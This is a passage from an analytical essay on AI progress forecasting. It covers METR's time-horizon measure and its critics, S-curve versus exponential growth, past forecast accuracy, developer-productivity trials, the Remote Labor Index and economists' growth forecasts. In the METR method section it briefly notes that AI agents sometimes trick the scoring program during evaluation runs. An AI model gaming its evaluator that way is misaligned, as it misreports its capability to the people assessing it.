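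The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes the two sides well. In the ordinary sense of the words, an extrapolator expects the curve to continue until there is a reason to think otherwise, while an empiricist wants to see results before believing in the next point. The essay sides with the extrapolators. It attributes people's repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness" and compares those who expect a mild outcome to people who plan to ride out a tsunami in a high-rise. The technology writer Naam sides with the empiricists in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He thinks forecasters did their best when they had no data from real work, and should become "AI empiricists" now that they have some.

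Extrapolators and empiricists are more alike than they seem. Extrapolators start from measurements, and an empiricist who has to plan for next year must assume something about how AI will perform then. Assuming that AI will stay as it is today is also an extrapolation, and it has been inaccurate in recent years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Both sides argue mostly about one measure, METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

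1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and correct the scores.
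4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).
5. At t = h the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer.
6. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. If the points lie near a straight line, growth is exponential, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

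The 80% horizon is calculated from the same curve, as h × 4^(−1/b), so it is not a separate measurement, although people often cite it as one.

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so the fair comparison is with a freelancer on the first day, who is much slower than someone who knows the project.

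### From seven months to four, or three

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) around 2030. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 moved that date about two and a half years earlier.

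In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and fitted the trend again. The result depends heavily on the first year included:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year (calculated from the doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Over three years, the slowest of these rates multiplies the time horizon by about 50 and the fastest by about 5,000, so two people can accept all of METR's measurements and still disagree by a factor of a hundred about the horizon in 2029. The argument for extending the recent trend is that developers began training reasoning models in 2024, so the older points reflect a different way of making progress. However, the long trend includes more models and has held through more changes of method, which is a reason to extend it instead.

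The time horizons of individual models have become hard to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By May, METR had added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published its newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design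 new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Objections to the chart

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but thought the exercise wrongly assumed that human time is a sensible measure of difficulty. A re-analysis by the statistician Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, partly supports him. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, tasks that take people half an hour are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, much as METR assumes. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold steps on the chart.

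This may have made progress between GPT-4 and o1 look faster than it was, because the horizon crossed exactly that stretch between those two models. But it can't explain the later growth. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. Even if the horizon for Opus 4.6 was only five hours, the bottom of METR's range, the doubling time was under five months.

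Other critics object to the choice of tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived because a program does the scoring, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He also thinks METR timed too few people, and that they were too much like its own staff. METR concedes most of the criticism of its tasks. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on a scoring program.

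METR defends the trend by arguing that it also holds for other kinds of work, even though the horizons differ in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other domains, including self-driving and operating a computer. Growth was exponential there too, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. On one set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, had no relation to how often a model succeeded. A researcher behind the original study, writing for METR (2026), admits not knowing why.

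Long tasks are scarce. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and it estimated how long the rest would take. The researcher says a colleague worries that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

The shortage also widens the error bars. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is five to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR responds that the slope matters more than any single point. If every human completion time were recorded as twice its true value, correcting the error would halve all the horizons without changing the slope. The doubling time would change only if the proportional error varied with task length.

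*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and make the doubling time wrong too.

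Naam's objection is harder to answer, because it uses data on real work inside AI companies. He reports that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. An expert can be up to ten times faster than the people METR times, which explains some of this gap but still leaves a factor of three or four. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of the chart implies.

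OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows faster growth at lower success rates. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend. The comparison is rough, because staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Still, the chart seems to greatly overstate the length of task one can safely delegate, but to be much more accurate about the pace of growth.

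### Exponential or S-shaped

A steady rise can also be the start of an S-curve. An exponential quantity keeps doubling at regular intervals, while logistic growth, the standard S-curve, slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling K. If both start at 1 with the same underlying rate, then after n doubling periods the exponential is 2^n and the logistic is K / (1 + (K − 1)/2^n).

| Doubling periods | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
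|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

After three periods, the exponential is only about 7% above the lower logistic curve. After six, it is 1.6 times as high, but METR's error bars have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction, so one measurement still wouldn't be enough to distinguish them. Measuring a series of models works better, though not early on. Estimating the ceiling is even harder. After three periods, curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 differ by only 6%. METR says it hasn't fitted a logistic curve for this reason. It has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

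The absence of a slowdown is weaker evidence of continued exponential growth than it may seem. On a logistic curve, a quantity at a quarter of its ceiling still grows at three quarters of its original proportional rate, and that slowdown would be hard to notice in data as noisy as METR's. A curve that looks exponential today could therefore be only two doublings below its ceiling.

In early 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's curve was an S-curve about to flatten. According to *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators*, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that same day that stayed on the exponential trend. The essay calls the paper debunked. The new models are strong evidence against a plateau in early 2026, but they don't rule out a later one.

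Kurzweil agrees that every technology levels off. As Fisher and Severini describe his view, each technology follows its own S-curve, and as one flattens, a new one takes over and rises more steeply. This "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth. Recent AI fits the pattern, since the main source of gains has shifted from training on more text to training in reasoning. But nothing guarantees that a successor will arrive in time, and Kurzweil bases his law on cases in which one did.

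Modis, who fits S-curves to the same kind of history, forecast that internet use would level off near 72%, but the share of people online in the United States and much of Europe has since passed 90%. Predicting a plateau is also extrapolation, though it may sound more cautious than predicting endless growth. It requires an estimate of the ceiling, which early data hardly constrain.

### Causes and obstacles

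A trend is safer to extend if one knows what drives it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls naming four drivers in March 2025: training on text, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), more computation for each answer, and the software that turns a model into an agent. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

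The usual reply is that these causes cost money. If each doubling takes several times more computing power, the trend lasts only as long as investors keep multiplying their budgets. Enthusiasts answer that the trend now has another cause, because AI does part of the research that improves AI.

The best evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains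 much of it. The two accounts can overlap, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without scaling up its training runs any faster.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they are right, the company as a whole is not close to 12 times as fast, and a trend in how quickly people work is a poor guide to the trend in what they produce.

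METR also saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, which bears directly on the third premise. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was unlikely to have been looking for confirmation.

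One possible obstacle to extending a trend is that reinforcement learning depends on checkable answers. Newsroom America notes that success in choosing a new research direction is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If progress depends mainly on work that a program can check, performance on that work could improve for years without similar gains elsewhere.

### How past forecasts turned out

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done well by expecting what leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

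Some of the forecasting errors are large. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the class of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, and Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

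Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether progress would stay on the faster trend seen since 2024 or fall back to the older one, so he often guessed halfway between them. He was also cautious about the economy, where he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

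The enthusiasts' boldest scenario, *AI 2027*, was somewhat too fast. Todd puts actual progress at 70% to 90% of its speed, although its revenue forecast was too low. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had also written a story in 2021 about the years up to 2026, which he reviews in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He foresaw AI assistants and the American restrictions on chips for China, though he expected the restrictions two years later than they came. He expected new chip factories too soon, and the flood of AI propaganda he feared didn't come, or at least not visibly.

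Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
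| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted too little progress on two benchmarks, slightly too much on one and almost exactly the right amount on another. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Most found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of the forecasters expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, so a good one-year forecast is little evidence for a forecaster's long-run view.

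The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the longest record of the three. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Most of the misses expected something too early. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened, but later. Its predictions were most accurate about what companies would do and least accurate about geopolitics and investment. The editors grade the predictions themselves, and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

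In Todd's scorecard, forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was, while in the State of AI Report's, the report's own forecasts were too early. This is partly because the two cover different kinds of questions. The State of AI Report predicts striking events, such as a particular takeover, within a year, and when such predictions fail, it is usually because the event didn't happen in time. Todd scores several forecasts of numbers that have been rising fast, which forecasters often underestimate. Scores on several benchmarks also rise together when models improve, so five forecasts that are all too low are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

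Timing also biases the record of forecasting errors. A forecast that something will happen in 2054 is wrong as soon as it happens earlier, but a forecast that it will happen by 2030 can't be proven wrong until 2030 is over. During a period of fast progress, forecasts that were too slow therefore show up as errors before forecasts that were too fast. The researchers who said 2054 were still wrong, but Todd's verdict is better supported for forecasts whose deadlines have passed than as a general finding that people underestimate AI.

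### Patel and Erdil

The views of Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, used to be hard to classify. He expected AI to transform the world eventually, but thought it lacked something important. Companies were paying experts to prepare training material for one skill after another, whereas he argued that a system close to human ability would learn on the job, as people do. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more.

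On November 13, Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* reports a video essay in which he said that AI equal to the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and may be only months away. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. His essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. He thinks that AI research will follow the same pattern, and that AI doing the research will then speed up everything else.

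The argument depends mostly on the step from mathematics to other fields. In the middle of the year, Patel had called mathematics a concrete preview of what AI will do elsewhere, in *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of a popular series of mathematics videos. But the same interview also gives a reason for caution. Three years earlier, Patel had asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson said it would turn out to be one more benchmark, and Patel now calls that answer wise and correct. AI research is more likely than most fields to repeat what happened in mathematics, since much of it is programming with measurable results. Extending the trend to medicine or management is harder to justify.

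Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate on November 27, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Epoch AI had earlier described his timeline as several decades, so he too may have changed his estimate, unless the two figures refer to different events.

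Erdil can accept METR's slope, and even that the trend will continue, without drawing Patel's conclusion from it. According to Epoch AI, he trusts benchmarks less than Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, does as a guide to how close such machines are. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Another benchmark record in mathematics would do little to close that gap. Fast progress on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgment would be much better evidence for Patel, but METR's staff have yet to find a use for any of the evaluations that models designed.

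## Whether capability shows up in work and the economy

Patel and Erdil disagree about when AI will match the best human experts. Even if they agreed, they could disagree about how soon anyone outside the AI companies would notice. In November 2026 the political commentator Richard Hanania separated two predictions that people often treat as one. The first is that AI will get much better very fast, and the second is that it will transform the world. He thinks the people who made the first prediction have clearly been right, which he says makes the lack of job losses, growth or change in daily life "even more puzzling".

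Distinguishing capability from usefulness and diffusion resolves part of the puzzle. Usefulness is how much a system improves real work after accounting for the money and effort needed to use it, including the time people spend checking and correcting its output. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, along with the changes organisations make to use it. Ana's AI showed capability when it wrote the hospital's rota program. The program is useful if it saves more time than her staff spend repairing it. Shorter waiting lists across the country would require diffusion, and diffusion would help only if bad rotas were part of the reason patients were waiting.

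### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument that the transformation will be slow is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI changes the economy when people use it in productive work, which can be long after a model gains an ability.
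2. Several stages lie in between: invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products built on them), adoption (a person's or company's decision to use a product) and wider diffusion.
3. Each stage has its own speed limits, and better models remove only some of them.
4. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to get through these stages.
5. So AI's transformative effects will probably take decades too.

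In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and the last stage, adaptation, might be software tailored to each user.

This argument could hold even if AI becomes very capable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future with AI far more advanced than today's, and they are much more skeptical about its consequences than its capability. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had moved towards their view because of that disappointment might have misunderstood it. The argument also doesn't cover every consequence. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can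 cause harm with AI without first going through slow organisational adoption.

Premise 3 is the one most in dispute, and the best evidence for it comes from software engineering, where models are especially capable and adoption has been fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that a person has checked and will answer for. AI mostly speeds up the middle part. Studies from before the current tools found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If coding takes a share s of the working time and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole job becomes

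1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. With instantaneous coding this is 1 / (1 − s), which gives a 1.1-fold gain at 9% and a 2.6-fold gain at 61%.

The calculation assumes that everything except coding takes as long as before. An enthusiast can reply that AI also finds bugs, writes tests and drafts specifications. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better models alone won't automate deciding and delivering, because both require people who understand the business and accept responsibility. Their answer fits what has happened so far, but it is a forecast when applied to future models, and the employment figures don't settle it. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that the number of software engineers in the US is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The essay treats this as reassuring, but over three years it would mean roughly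 9% fewer jobs than otherwise, a noticeable effect for one profession.

### Whether AI can speed up its own spread

The strongest reply is that history may be a poor guide, because earlier technologies didn't improve or install themselves. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, finds that the economic evidence largely fits the "normal" view, but observes that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets. If AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the pace of invention may have no precedent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

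The economist Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies METR's assessment of Anthropic as the main evidence that something like an intelligence explosion has begun. In that assessment, METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These facts are a reason to publish the redacted evidence, but they don't show that METR's estimate is wrong. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* accepts that AI helps to improve AI, but calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

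AI could also speed up its own adoption. A company that buys a new machine has to train people and rearrange work around it, but an AI able to do a whole office job could read the manuals and join meetings as a new employee does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called this a "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to find it easier to use than earlier, weaker systems, so the economic effect might come suddenly. Individuals have adopted AI quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, so these figures are weak evidence of how deeply businesses rely on AI.

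Narayanan has since restated the thesis twice in ways that address this reply. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He also argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In September, Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research work AI does. Narayanan responded that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that an automated process need not bring faster progress. He noted that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, and people to do the hard-to-define work in between.

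Narayanan concedes a good deal with the July condition. Clark thinks the event that Narayanan says could end the framework's usefulness is more likely than not by 2028, so on the speed of invention the two sides disagree mainly about whether and when it will happen. They still disagree about what would follow. Narayanan thinks the bottlenecks outside the laboratory would remain, whereas a drop-in remote worker would remove many of them. Narayanan and Kapoor have written a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, setting out where the two camps agree.

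### METR's trial of experienced developers

The most quoted measurement of AI's usefulness is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, when coding tools were much weaker than they are now. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes how 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they already knew well. They listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

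The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24% and afterwards thought it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. This gap between perceived and actual time is the trial's most lasting result, because it shows that even experts can be wrong about whether a tool is saving them time. The slowdown itself is less certain, since its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%.

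METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR worried more about the developers and tasks missing from the sample. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, including one who avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who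 ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, could hardly tell how long a task had taken them.

METR believes these problems probably made AI look less helpful than it was, and calls the data "very weak evidence" of how large the speedup had become. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and a design in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

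Both sides have overstated what these trials show. Skeptics cited the 19% slowdown as a finding about AI and programming in general, although METR had warned that it was not evidence that AI fails to speed up most developers. Enthusiasts later announced that a new study had found an 18% productivity boost, but Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR considered its own data too compromised to be reliable.

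The refusals show that people value these tools. One developer compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. But people might value a tool that makes work less tiring even if it saves no time.

A survey that METR (2026) published in May found much larger self-reported gains. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and the median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the trial studied different people and measured speed rather than value. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, gave lower estimates than any other group.

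### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, compares finished work by AI agents and human professionals on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

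The index is much closer to paid work than most benchmarks are, and its sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only on artificial tests. But someone has decided what to build and written the brief before the AI starts, so the index mostly measures the middle of the job, in Narayanan and Kapoor's terms.

The rise may also have changed usefulness more than a reader would guess from the two percentages. Suppose a project takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, checking its work takes c hours, and after a failure the person starts from scratch. The expected time with AI is c + (1 − p)T, so trying the agent saves time only if c < pT. For a ten-hour project, a success rate of 2.5% means checking must take less than 15 minutes, and hardly anyone can check a building plan that quickly. At 41.3%, the limit is about four hours. A tool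 can therefore improve for years without being worth using and then quickly become worthwhile for many jobs, which would make past adoption a poor guide to the next few years.

### Business use and productivity

AI adoption in the United States is broad but still shallow. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Census Bureau surveys show that a quarter of all businesses and over 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

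The national statistics look ordinary. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Unemployment was 4.0% in November. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but Axios attributes the upward revision of that figure partly to investment in the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its models prove useful, so growth from this investment reflects investors' confidence in AI and does not show that AI makes work more productive.

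Layoff counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs because they can overstate or understate it. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of over 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they were already using. New York State asks employers to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies gain little by ticking the box, so the true number may be higher. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer people, as the research cited in the essay suggests, layoff counts won't capture the effect.

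### What weak aggregate figures can rule out

If AI did 10% of all the work in an economy instantly and at no cost, and the rest took as long as before, output per hour would see a one-time rise of about 11%. Current use implies far less. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily each saved a tenth of their hours, and employers turned all of that time into extra output, output per hour would rise by about 1.6%, or half a percentage point a year over three years. Ordinary fluctuations can easily hide a gain of that size. Some achievements, such as solving a Millennium Prize problem, add almost nothing to GDP.

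Weak aggregate figures can refute some claims about usefulness, but not a claim that a model can do a particular task. If half of all workers had doubled the value of their work, as many of METR's respondents believe they have, the economy would be about 50% larger. The respondents may be right about themselves, but workers in general have not made gains anywhere near that large.

Other figures would be harder to explain if AI were as useful as enthusiasts say. Productivity growth might stay near 2% even after most employees had used AI every day for several years, for work that fills much of their time. Or agents might succeed on nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index at a small fraction of the human price, while clients kept paying people the same rates for the same kind of work. That would suggest the index leaves out something clients pay for.

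The "normal" view would be hard to defend if productivity growth stayed far above its historical range for several years, or if employment fell steeply across many office occupations within a year or two of a new generation of models. A single quarter of strong productivity growth would not be enough. Slow changes are the hardest to interpret. For example, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 that their share is below half. If AI were replacing labour, this share would probably fall, but it could also fall for other reasons.

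### What economists and AI specialists expect

Expert forecasts are consistent with Hanania's distinction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants estimated the probabilities of three scenarios for AI capability in 2030, and forecast economic growth both overall and assuming a given scenario occurred. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

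| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Even if it happens, their median forecast is for a growth rate the US last sustained over a decade in 1992–2001. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, lists their reasons, including the decades that passed before electrification and computers raised productivity, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. But small differences in growth compound, so by 2050 growth of 3.5% a year would make the economy 25% larger than growth of 2.5% would.

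Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. This is evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people mostly agree on the economics and disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive. A person's overall forecast is roughly an average of the growth they expect in each scenario, weighted by its probability. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 14% chance and differ only in the growth they expect in that case, 1% versus 7%. Their overall forecasts differ by 0.84 percentage points. If they instead agreed on 3.5% growth with rapid progress and 2.5% without, but gave rapid progress chances of 7% and 20%, their forecasts would differ by only 0.13 points.

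That finding is about a small and unusual group. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121, and the economists who replied were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the economists' answers to correct for this made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for a particular interest in AI among people willing to spend about eight hours on a survey.

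The forecasts of capability may already be too low. Economists gave a 39% chance to the "slow" scenario, in which AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, as cheaply and reliably as a person. Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which includes many kinds of work besides software, suggests that AI was approaching that level by November 2026. The economists' forecast of ordinary economic growth, though, has so far been accurate.

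## Arguments from how language models work

Tests, trends and economic figures are all evidence about what AI has done. Many skeptics argue instead from how a language model works, and if they are right, much of that evidence hardly matters. The common version of their argument is short:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text.
2. Nothing that learns by predicting text can understand, reason or discover.
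3. So this model cannot understand, reason or discover.

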